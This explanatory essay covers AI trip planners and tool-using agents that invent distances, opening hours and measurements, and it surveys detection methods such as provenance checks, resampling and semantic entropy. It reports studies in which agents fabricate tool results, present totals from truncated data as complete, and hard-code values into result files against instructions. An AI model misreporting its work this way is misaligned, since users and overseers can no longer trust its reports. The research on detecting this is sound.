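Distances and travel times should come from a routing service, which calculates them from a map of the roads. Ye and Lin's system does this and then works out when the traveller reaches each stop:

next arrival = this arrival + time spent here + road distance / speed

If the routing service is unavailable, the system estimates the distance by multiplying the straight-line distance by 1.4. The result could be far too low where a mountain or a bay lies in the way, but even a rough calculation catches the worst errors. Bodog describes an AI-planned "day trip" from Hanoi that covered 1,400 km there and back. At an average of 60 km/h, the driving alone would take more than 23 hours.

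The time spent at each stop is often an assumption too. Elmahallawy and Eldawy's software allows 30 minutes per stop if the user gives a time limit but no durations, while Ye and Lin use a default average of 60 minutes. Over six stops, the difference is 3 hours, so the plan should include the figure it uses.

Opening hours should come from the operator. The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service publishes them for the real thermal pool at Hastings, which is open from 10:00 to 16:00 for most of the year and from 9:00 to 17:00 in high summer. In a constructed example, a traveller in June reaches a café at 13:15, stays for an hour and then drives for 75 minutes:

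13:15 + 1:00 + 1:15 = 15:30

The traveller arrives before the pool closes, which is all that Ye and Lin's formula for opening hours requires. But an hour's swim would last until 16:30. A stricter check requires the whole visit to fall within opening hours:

opening time ≤ arrival

arrival + length of visit ≤ closing time

The plan fails this check in June but would pass in January. The published hours also include 11 February in both seasons, so a visitor on that day would have to ask which hours apply.

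The last departure matters as much as the closing time. According to Punkufer, ChatGPT told a couple that the last ropeway down Mount Misen in Japan left at 17:30. They climbed the mountain for the sunset and got stuck at the top because the ropeway had already closed.

### A search that confirms the error

Between July 2025 and January 2026, a web search for Weldborough Hot Springs would probably have found the Tasmania Tours article. It came from a real tour company and listed the springs alongside real ones, so a careful traveller might well have taken it as confirmation. A chatbot that searches the web could have made the same mistake. Its recommendation would have been grounded, because the user could trace it to a cited source, but the springs would still have been invented. Tracing a claim to a web page does not verify it if the page's author had no evidence for it.

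A search would have been more useful in Peru. Fialka found no mention of the Sacred Canyon from before the BBC's story, and the lack of earlier mentions should have made the tourists suspicious.

Two sources are *independent* if neither got its information from the other or from a source they share. The reliability of a piece of information depends on how many independent origins it has, not on how many pages repeat it. Suppose each origin has a 10% chance of being wrong. If three pages copy one origin, there is a 10% chance that all three are wrong, compared with 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if each page has its own independent origin.

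By this standard, the many pages about the Peruvian tourists count as one source. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland* cites the OECD's database for the invented canyon. The OECD's summary draws on news articles, and their story traces back to the BBC and its one witness. At least three American broadcasters carried the same text from Bodog on their sites. Articles give the price of the trip as $160, €140 or €150, which is probably one figure converted at different rates.

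The evidence that Weldborough has no hot springs is better, although many of the articles about it are also copies. RNZ (2026), for example, republished the CNN report. But Probert knows the town, and Hennessey admitted an error that damaged his own business. The regional tourism site's page on the Weldborough Hotel recommends mountain-bike trails and describes the area's tin mining and sapphires, but doesn't mention hot springs, which would surely attract guests if there were any.

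Map databases can also draw on the same information as other sources. Elmahallawy and Eldawy took descriptions of places from OpenStreetMap, Wikipedia and Wikidata, and used a language model to write the missing ones from the map's data. If a generated description of a park includes a playground, the traveller still needs to find out whether anyone has seen it. Asking the chatbot again doesn't provide another source, even if it repeats its answer. A short phone call to the Weldborough Hotel would have settled whether the springs existed.

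## Measurements an agent reports but never took

A language model with the right tools can look up a road distance or an opening time itself. An *agent* is a model that calls tools and reports on the results. The tools are programs that, for example, read files, query databases or run code. To call one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Other software then runs the tool and adds its output to the text the model continues from. When this works, the agent can copy a measurement from the output instead of inventing one.

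When a tool call fails, the agent gets an error message or only part of the data, but the user still wants a number. The agent can try again, look elsewhere or report that it couldn't get one. It can also make up a plausible number, and its reply may not reveal that it did. Suppose an agent tries to measure the distance from the village hall to the car park on a satellite image, but the image never loads. If it replies "The car park is 31 m from the door, measured on the satellite image", the claim about measuring is false even if the distance is 31 m.

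### Breaking the tools on purpose

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail in controlled ways and recorded what agents did next. They wrote 30 tasks that needed two to seven tool calls, each with a known answer and another way to reach it if the first failed. The agents worked with real files and databases and a local web server. The researchers set up one of nine faults in each of 2,100 runs.

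Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the final answers with the correct ones. It counted answers as fabricated if they stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as honest failures if they reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
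| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a high success rate doesn't mean that an agent reports its failures honestly. The two Llama models are old and Haiku is small, so the strongest current agents may do better.

The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did.

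| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success: incomplete or degraded data, no error | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
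| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial success caused the most fabrication in every model. Even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of partial-success runs. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent gave their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750. The agent calculated the $32,000 from data it had received, so the figure isn't strictly an invented detail, but the claim that it covers every row is false.

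The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of incomplete data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault was triggered, it changed nothing. In some of these, for example, the tool had returned only one row, so there was nothing to cut.

### Accepting the first result

Most fabrication occurred in runs with few retries. Among runs with permanent faults, agents fabricated 20.7% of answers when they had retried a visibly failing call at most once, 11.9% after two retries and 7.0% after three or more. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents seldom fabricate after many failed attempts. More often, an agent accepts bad data the first time and bases its answer on it, a pattern the researchers call *silent ingestion*.

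These figures don't show that retrying prevents fabrication. Runs with truncated results fall in the group with the fewest retries, because truncation causes no visible error, and they raise that group's fabrication rate. Among runs with permission or login errors, the rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of a tool's result affects how often agents fabricate answers. The researchers kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated 35.2% of answers when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data were unavailable.

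Written reasoning before each action helped the agents notice problems. Without it, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all runs, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Telling the agents to report missing data and never make up a value reduced fabrications to 13.7%. But this instruction didn't help with partial success, where the fabrication rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

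### A call and an answer in one output

Some agents report a tool's result when no tool has run, and the software around the model can be part of the cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. The share of runs with an invented tool result ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

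Gurram's software allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. When a model did this, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran. The answer contained a result the model had predicted, such as a temperature for a city whose weather it had never looked up.

The same model can behave differently with other software. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% of runs when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A developer can prevent this error by stopping the model's output as soon as it writes a call, or by rejecting any output that contains both a call and an answer.

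### Result files without results

An agent can also run a program that writes invented numbers to a file. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 30 physics papers. In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code but ran into errors, slow performance or calculations that didn't converge. It then filled the result files with hard-coded values or with numbers from simplified formulas or fitted curves, although the instructions forbade hard-coded results.

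In one task, the agent built much of a program for simulating interacting quantum particles, but the scripts that produced the figures did not use it. Instead, they plotted exponential curves with decay rates the agent had hard-coded, and the values in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of their instructions during long tasks. Requiring a result file, like requiring a form field, may also encourage agents to invent values, and training often rewards guessing.

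In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe similar incidents with agents they built to analyse climate data. After a download failed, agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate-model output. In another session, the data table was empty, but the system still wrote a fluent answer without warning the user. The researchers collected 28 incidents to illustrate what can go wrong, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

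### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number can come from a real experiment and still be false where it appears. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers in research papers written by AI agents against the files the agents had produced. They set aside 45 that weren't results, such as settings. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right source and found 53 unsupported.

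Of those 53 numbers, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and the other 6 didn't appear at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. Some of the 6 absent numbers came from earlier publications and others may have come from calculations the agent never saved, so even these weren't necessarily invented.

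However, the split may overstate misattribution, because the files contain so many numbers that a wrong one often matches something by coincidence. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% still matched an entry somewhere. At that rate, about 47 of 53 invented numbers would also match, which is the same count the researchers found. Numbers an agent made up might match less often than these near misses, but we can't tell from the count whether the agent misattributed numbers or invented them.

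One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for the agent's own method, but in the files that score belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to beat, which looks like a real misattribution. Another paper reported a multiplier of 1.57. The only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, and that could easily be a coincidence.

### 392 kilometres from the sea

One of the climate agents stated that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", but the data it had received did not include that distance. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the figure as roughly right and attribute it to the model's prior.

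A reviewer who looked only for false statements might let this pass, but the distance is still invented, like a lucky guess at the hall's size. If it matters, code can calculate it from the city's coordinates and a map of the coast.

### The provenance check

A *provenance check* traces each number in a report to the record of where it came from. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, calls this trace a receipt and argues that readers should ask for one rather than rely on a model's stated confidence. In Sánchez's chart-reading test, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% and got 84.3% of the answers right, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89.3% and got 97.1% right.

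The check has five steps:

1. Extract each number from the report, with its unit and the object it describes.
2. Look for the number in the tool outputs, allowing for rounding. An output between 14.15 and 14.25 matches a reported 14.2.
3. If it isn't there, try to recalculate it from numbers that are.
4. Confirm that the unit, the object and the run agree with the source.
5. Mark every remaining number as unsupported.

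In a constructed example, an agent reads a survey file that gives the village hall as 14.2 m by 9.6 m and its kitchen as 4.35 m deep. The agent also requests a satellite image, but the request times out.

| In the agent's report | In the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hall is 14.2 m deep | Hall depth, 14.2 m | Supported |
| The floor area is 136.3 m² | 14.2 × 9.6 = 136.32 | Supported by calculation |
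| The stage is 4.35 m deep | Kitchen depth, 4.35 m | Misattributed |
| The car park is 31 m from the door | Satellite image timed out | Unsupported |

The software that runs the tools has to write the log, because a model can invent a log entry as easily as a measurement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude the agent's own notes, code and prose from the evidence for the same reason. If the evidence is a result file, the program that wrote it needs checking too, or the hard-coded values in PRBench would count as supported. Kuznetsov and colleagues scan an agent's code before it runs and block it if it uses random numbers as climate data. Comparing reported values with the log assumes the tool outputs are correct, so it can't catch a dimension that a tool misread from a drawing.

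To confirm the object, the check should use the request that the tool actually received, because a logged temperature for Manchester wouldn't support a claim about London. Gurram altered a single detail of the agent's first call after the model had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester, and the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In more than half of the answers that became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right details.

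Extracting the numbers can itself introduce errors. Gurram tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. Only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as measurements. These percentages are rough because the method for marking answers wrong was crude. Alfaqeeh and colleagues avoid such false alarms by ignoring whole numbers, but their program would also skip the 392 km and a hall depth of 12 m. Extracting every number that has a unit makes more sense for a plan.

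### Matching the words as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues automated the comparison of objects and runs by counting shared words. Their program collects the words around the number in the paper (*C*) and the words that label a matching entry in the files (*E*), then calculates:

score = (words in both *C* and *E*) / (√(words in either) × √(words in *C*))

If the paper and the file both have "hall depth", the score is 2/(√2 × √2) = 1. The program requires at least 0.12. In one paper, an encoder's result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program rejected it.

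The program also tests for coincidence. It changes the last digits of the number to produce ten slightly different values, called decoys, and scores each the same way. It certifies the original number only if its score is higher than every decoy's.

The table shows how four methods handled the 211 results the researchers labelled by hand. A good method accepts few unsupported numbers and many traceable ones.

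| Method | Unsupported numbers accepted | Traceable numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 94% | 100% |
| Word score | 15% | 60% |
| Word score and decoys | 13% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 given the three best matches | 36% | 95% |

A check that only searched the files for each value accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. It can't catch misattributed numbers, which by definition appear in the files.

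The decoys help more with invented numbers than in this table, where they seem to add little. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the program altered numbers that were certainly wrong, it certified 18.9% of them using the word score alone and 1.3% with the decoys added.

The program can still match two different measurements because they share a word. If the paper has "stage depth" and the file has "kitchen depth", the score is 1/(√3 × √2) = 0.41, well above the threshold, so the program could certify the kitchen's 4.35 m as the depth of the stage. Matching objects by identifier, as in an inventory check, avoids this error.

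The strict method raises many false alarms. Of the 126 numbers the program left uncertified, 80 were traceable. "Unsupported" should therefore mean that nobody has yet found the source, and a person should check the number before rejecting it. Claude Opus 5.5 could help decide which numbers to check first, since it recognised most of the traceable ones. Both methods accepted 52 of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable.

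Better records would make reported numbers easier to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend putting descriptive labels in result files and using code to insert values into the report, so that the model never retypes them. The program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents they studied. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of numbers that can be traced, and Astra's comes from just four papers.

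### Correct sums of incomplete data

Kaynar and colleagues tested a check of this kind on agents during their runs. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched for errors and advised the agent. Code then rejected the final answer if none of its main values appeared in a tool output, or if a total didn't match the rows it came from. The agent could revise a rejected answer once. Fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

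In an earlier version, the watching model simply judged whether each answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The code also sometimes rejected correct answers because it misidentified the total that the task required, and it accepted answers in which only one of the main values was real.

The system was least effective on partial success, where the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the final model-based check on whether the answer addressed the question, the rate was 40.7%. Only an error activated the watching model, and truncated data produce no error, so the model stayed inactive in 224 of the 324 runs.

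Checking the arithmetic also fails to catch a total based on incomplete data. Suppose the village hall keeps its 80 chairs in four cupboards, holding 24, 20, 20 and 16. The agent reads the inventory, receives only the first two rows and reports 44 chairs. The provenance check finds 24 and 20 in the tool output, adds them and gets 44, so the number passes.

To catch this, the software needs a figure for how much data should have arrived. It could get the number of rows from the database in a separate request and compare that number, four in this case, with the two rows the agent received. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that every delivery of data include a list of what the agent requested, what arrived and what is missing.

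The software should compile that list from the data itself. In one incident, a tool received a request for data from a period that ended in the future and returned only the dates available so far. It reported that it had delivered the whole period and saved the incomplete file under the full date range, so later requests would have received the same incomplete data.

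## Detecting an invented number without a source

When there is no drawing, inventory or tool log to compare a number with, the only option is to question the model. A model that has read a hall's width in a file will probably give the same width every time, while one that is guessing might give 8 m, then 10 m, then 7.5 m. Most detection methods for this situation rely on that difference. They estimate how certain the model is of a number and treat uncertainty as a sign of guessing, but they can't show where the number came from.

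### Asking the same question again

Resampling means asking a model the same question several times. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because the model may repeat its first answer if that answer is in its context.

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, was an early method of this kind. It generates several passages on the same subject and checks whether they are consistent, without consulting any outside source (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). Also in 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect arbitrary wrong answers.

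Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "the hall is 8 m wide" and "its width is 8 m" count as one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure. Software compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group. If the two imply each other, the new answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts another. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, gives the formula:

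semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If all the answers fall into one group, the entropy is zero. If five answers fall into five different groups, it is log 5, or 1.61 with natural logarithms.

### How close two measurements must be

Researchers designed this grouping for sentences, and it handles numbers badly. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that the software that compares meanings often fails to match "20" with "twenty", so the paper converts number words to digits first.

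Deciding whether 7.9 m and 8.0 m are the same answer is harder, because the tolerance has to come from what the user will do with the number. They are the same for a seating plan, where the difference only narrows an aisle by 10 cm, but not for a cupboard built to fill the wall from end to end, because a cupboard 10 cm too long won't go in.

Suppose a model gives the hall's width in five conversations as 8.0, 8.0, 7.9, 8.1 and 10.0 m. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) groups two answers only if their values match within 1%. The 7.9 and the 8.1 each differ from 8.0 by slightly more than that, so the five answers form four groups and the entropy is 1.33, which suggests wide disagreement. With a tolerance of 0.2 m, the same answers form two groups and the entropy is 0.50, which suggests near agreement.

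The order of the answers can also change how they are grouped. With a tolerance of 0.2 m, 8.0 matches both 7.8 and 8.2, but 7.8 and 8.2 don't match each other. If each new answer is compared with the first one in a group, all three go together when 8.0 comes first, but 8.2 starts a new group when 7.8 comes first.

Measuring the spread directly avoids grouping. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) ask for each nutritional value repeatedly, take the median, and measure the spread with the median absolute deviation, which Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei also used to find a drawing's scale. For the five widths, the median is 8.0 m and the median absolute deviation is 0.1 m, so the stray 10.0 m hardly affects either figure. The standard deviation would be 0.9 m, nearly all of it due to that one answer. A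 user could accept a spread of 0.1 m when planning seats, but not when ordering the cupboard.

### Detection rates for numbers

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) tested several ways to find errors in agents' reports. Resampling the model and checking its answers against each other caught 52% of wrong counts, 41% of wrong facts and 38% of invented tool calls. Checking against records of the tool calls caught 88%, 89% and 94%, so records are a much better check when they exist.

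In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited agreement on a larger scale, using 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. Each question got 50 answers at a time. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options.

Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right. The correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 for AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 for GPQA. Agreement is probably more informative on AIME because two wrong calculations seldom give the same answer when there are a thousand possible numbers, whereas even random answers often match when there are only four options.

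Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence for a hall's width than for the answers in either test. A model can reach the same AIME answer each time because it solves the problem correctly each time. If nobody has given the model the hall's width, it has nothing to calculate the width from, so any agreement must come from its tendency to produce certain numbers.

Repeating a question also leaves errors that other checks can remove. For 30 ingredients with known values, Izzard and colleagues found that the median of repeated answers had a typical error of 31.9% in the nutrient figures. Adding consistency checks and evidence from the web reduced the error to 10.1%. One of those checks works like a dimension chain, because the parts of a nutrient have to add up to its total. The researchers treat close agreement between answers as a sign that the model's estimate is stable, though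 it may still be wrong.

Some models give nearly the same number each time they are asked the same question. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model forecast the answers in 6,075 survey responses by finance executives, three times each. About 96% of the variation in the forecasts was between survey responses, and very little was between repeats. Comparing three nearly identical answers does little to help a reader tell a good forecast from a bad one.

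### A default that wins the vote

Resampling assumes that invented numbers vary. Suppose a model knows nothing about the village hall but has a default width of 8 m, which it gives with probability 0.6. Miura's furnished rooms suggest that this is realistic, since one pair of dimensions accounted for around half to two-thirds of Gemma's rooms of each type. The probability that at least three of five answers give the default is:

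10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

About 68% of the time, a majority of the answers give the same width, even though the model has no information about it. In all of these cases the median is 8 m and the median absolute deviation is zero, so the deviation shows no uncertainty.

Asking more times makes this worse. With 50 answers, the default is the majority answer about 90% of the time. The extra answers give a better estimate of how often the model outputs 8 m, but they add no information about the hall.

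*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) puts a limit on what repetition can add. If *N* answers from one model have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The result never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *N* becomes. In that study, models judged the same items ten times each. By its figures, ten judgements in the median case were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would hardly have been worth more. The models were sorting items into classes, so the figure for measurements may differ.

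Disagreement is much better evidence than agreement. Imagine a company whose plans contain equal numbers of widths read from attachments and widths the model invented. When the company resamples them, at least three of five answers match for 99% of the widths read from attachments and for 68% of the invented ones. If a width passes this test, the probability that it is invented falls only from 50% to 41%:

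0.68 / (0.68 + 0.99) = 0.41

If it fails, the probability rises to 97%:

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.01) = 0.97

The company can safely send every width that fails to a person for checking, but it has learned little about the ones that pass.

### Confident errors

Research on factual questions confirms that models repeat some errors almost every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four fairly small open models trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's most likely answer. They tested whether semantic entropy could tell errors from correct answers.

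The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If every sample repeats the error, the entropy is close to zero, at least as low as for most correct answers. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. So in larger models, resampling may miss a greater share of the errors that remain.

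Similarly, Ding found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the GPQA results, and that 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less consistently but was about as accurate. On questions like these, a planning tool that accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would accept nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that models repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in a different setting, such as a message from a child working on a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones passed the researchers' threshold for certainty. This held whether they measured certainty by semantic entropy or by either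 of two measures based on token probabilities. Models trained to follow instructions were more certain of their errors than the versions without that training.

Simhi and colleagues excluded questions the models couldn't answer, and a question about an unknown hall would be one of these. Their result is still relevant to planning because it shows that the setting of a question can produce a confident error even when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. A model may be able to identify that nobody gave the hall's width and still supply one when it writes a plan.

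These rates depend on who decides that an answer is wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers. Automatic methods agreed with people much less than two people agreed with each other, often because they marked a correct extra detail as a hallucination. Tan and colleagues used a language model for their labels, so their exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Labelling is easier when the answer is a single number.

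### Asking a second model

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the smaller Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error. They used this difference to improve detection of such self-consistent errors. In every comparison, a small classifier given the internal states of two models beat one given only the first model's.

Other studies suggest that models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. Random choices among three wrong options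 would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, as did more accurate models.

The 9.6% and the 87% are calculated over different sets of cases. Tan and colleagues counted every question that the first model got consistently wrong, including those that the second got right, whereas the Colombian figure covers only models that were wrong. The second kind of figure is more relevant to the village hall, because neither model has any information about the hall and either could be right only by luck. Multiple choice also exaggerates the agreement, because a question has far fewer wrong options than a hall has possible widths.

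If a second model gives 11 m where the first gave 8 m, the user has learned with little effort that at least one of them is wrong. If both give 8 m, the number may still be wrong, because two models trained on much the same text aren't independent sources and may have the same default. It is better to use a second model from a different developer, but the risk remains. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models.

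### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how certain it is. Its stated confidence might be *calibrated*, meaning that statements made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Or it might only rank the numbers by how likely they are to be right, so that the user knows which to check first.

The uncertainty that recent models state for their numerical predictions only weakly indicates which predictions are most wrong. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, had seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, predict properties of molecules from examples and give a standard deviation with each prediction. On three datasets that the models showed no sign of having memorised, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and at best 0.46. Conventional statistical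 methods did about as well.

On a fourth dataset, which most of the models had partly memorised, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.6. Stated uncertainty was lower for molecules whose values the models could recall. So it seems to partly separate recalled values from estimated ones, which is close to what a reader of a plan wants to know.

Calibration is poorer, at least in older models. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and to give a range that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%,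 and 64% when it was 99%.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with *conformal prediction*, which needs a set of similar questions with known answers. A planning company could do the same with halls it has measured. It asks the model for a 90% range for each hall and records how far the true width falls outside, counting a width inside the range as a negative distance. With 19 halls, it sorts the 19 distances and takes the 18th smallest, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that distance is 1.5 m, the company widens every new range by 1.5 m at each end, so "7 to 9 m" becomes "5.5 to 10.5 m". On average, such ranges contain the true width at least 90% of the time, as long as the new halls resemble the measured ones. The ranges only show what halls are usually like, so they give no information specific to the hall in question.

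A confidence score tuned on one kind of question may not work on another, so one tuned on trivia may be useless for room dimensions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer to decide which of a model's trivia answers to release. It released more answers than a filter based on the model's own confidence (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). But on a second set of factual questions, scored with a penalty for errors, it did worse than a system that never answered.

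Resampling and asking the model for its confidence seem to work about equally well. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement between resampled answers, 0.21 with the model's stated confidence, and 0.19 with *P(True)*, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked if an answer is correct. With so few questions, the differences could be chance. P(True) does have an advantage on self-consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on them, which is poor but better than semantic entropy.

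### Questioning each claim separately

In *chain-of-verification*, which Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model drafts an answer, lists questions that would test the claims in it, answers those questions without rereading the draft, and then revises the draft. If the model reread its plan while answering, it might repeat an invented measurement, such as 8 m, that appears throughout.

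The questions may also help with an invented dimension, because a question on its own doesn't leave a gap that the model has to fill, as a plan does and as the form with a required field did in Usman's experiment. "How wide is the hall?" still implies that there is an answer, whereas "Does the request give the hall's width?" allows the model to say no. If the request is short, though, the user can search it faster.

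The evidence for chain-of-verification is less favourable. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares its own method with seven others, including chain-of-verification, on biographies and other long factual answers from five models. When both methods kept the same amount of information, chain-of-verification left a higher share of false claims, by an average of 15.6 percentage points for biographies and 20.6 for the other answers. This comparison doesn't show how many errors chain-of-verification removed from the drafts, so it may still be better than no check.

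### Changing the name of the hall

Another test is to change a detail that shouldn't affect the number. For example, if the user attached the hall's dimensions, renaming Ashby Hall as Thornley Hall in the request shouldn't change the width. If the model then gives 9.5 m instead of 8 m, the width didn't come from the attachment. The user should ask several times under each name, because the answer might change even when the name doesn't.

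If the model may have learned the width of the real Ashby Hall from a website, a different name would be a good reason for a different number. Changing the date of the event is safer, because the date can't affect the size of any hall.

A more revealing version of this test is to change the size of the audience. A real hall has the same width however many people attend. If the width rises from 8 m to 12 m when the user asks for 160 seats instead of 80, the model is making up the width to fit the audience.

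If the number stays the same, it may be a default that the model gives for every hall. Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that rewording won't expose all such errors. They asked the same questions in two settings, and confident errors occurred on the same questions more often than chance would explain. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) combines rewording with resampling by asking several versions of the question and grouping all the answers. This should catch numbers that depend on the wording, but a default that the model gives for every version would still look certain.

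### Replacing a number with a vaguer claim

When a model is unsure of a detail, it can do more than keep it or delete it. Goren and colleagues' method, *Selective Abstraction*, replaces the detail with a more general claim. A model that is unsure whether Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 might still be confident of the year. The method has four stages:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
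2. It splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact.
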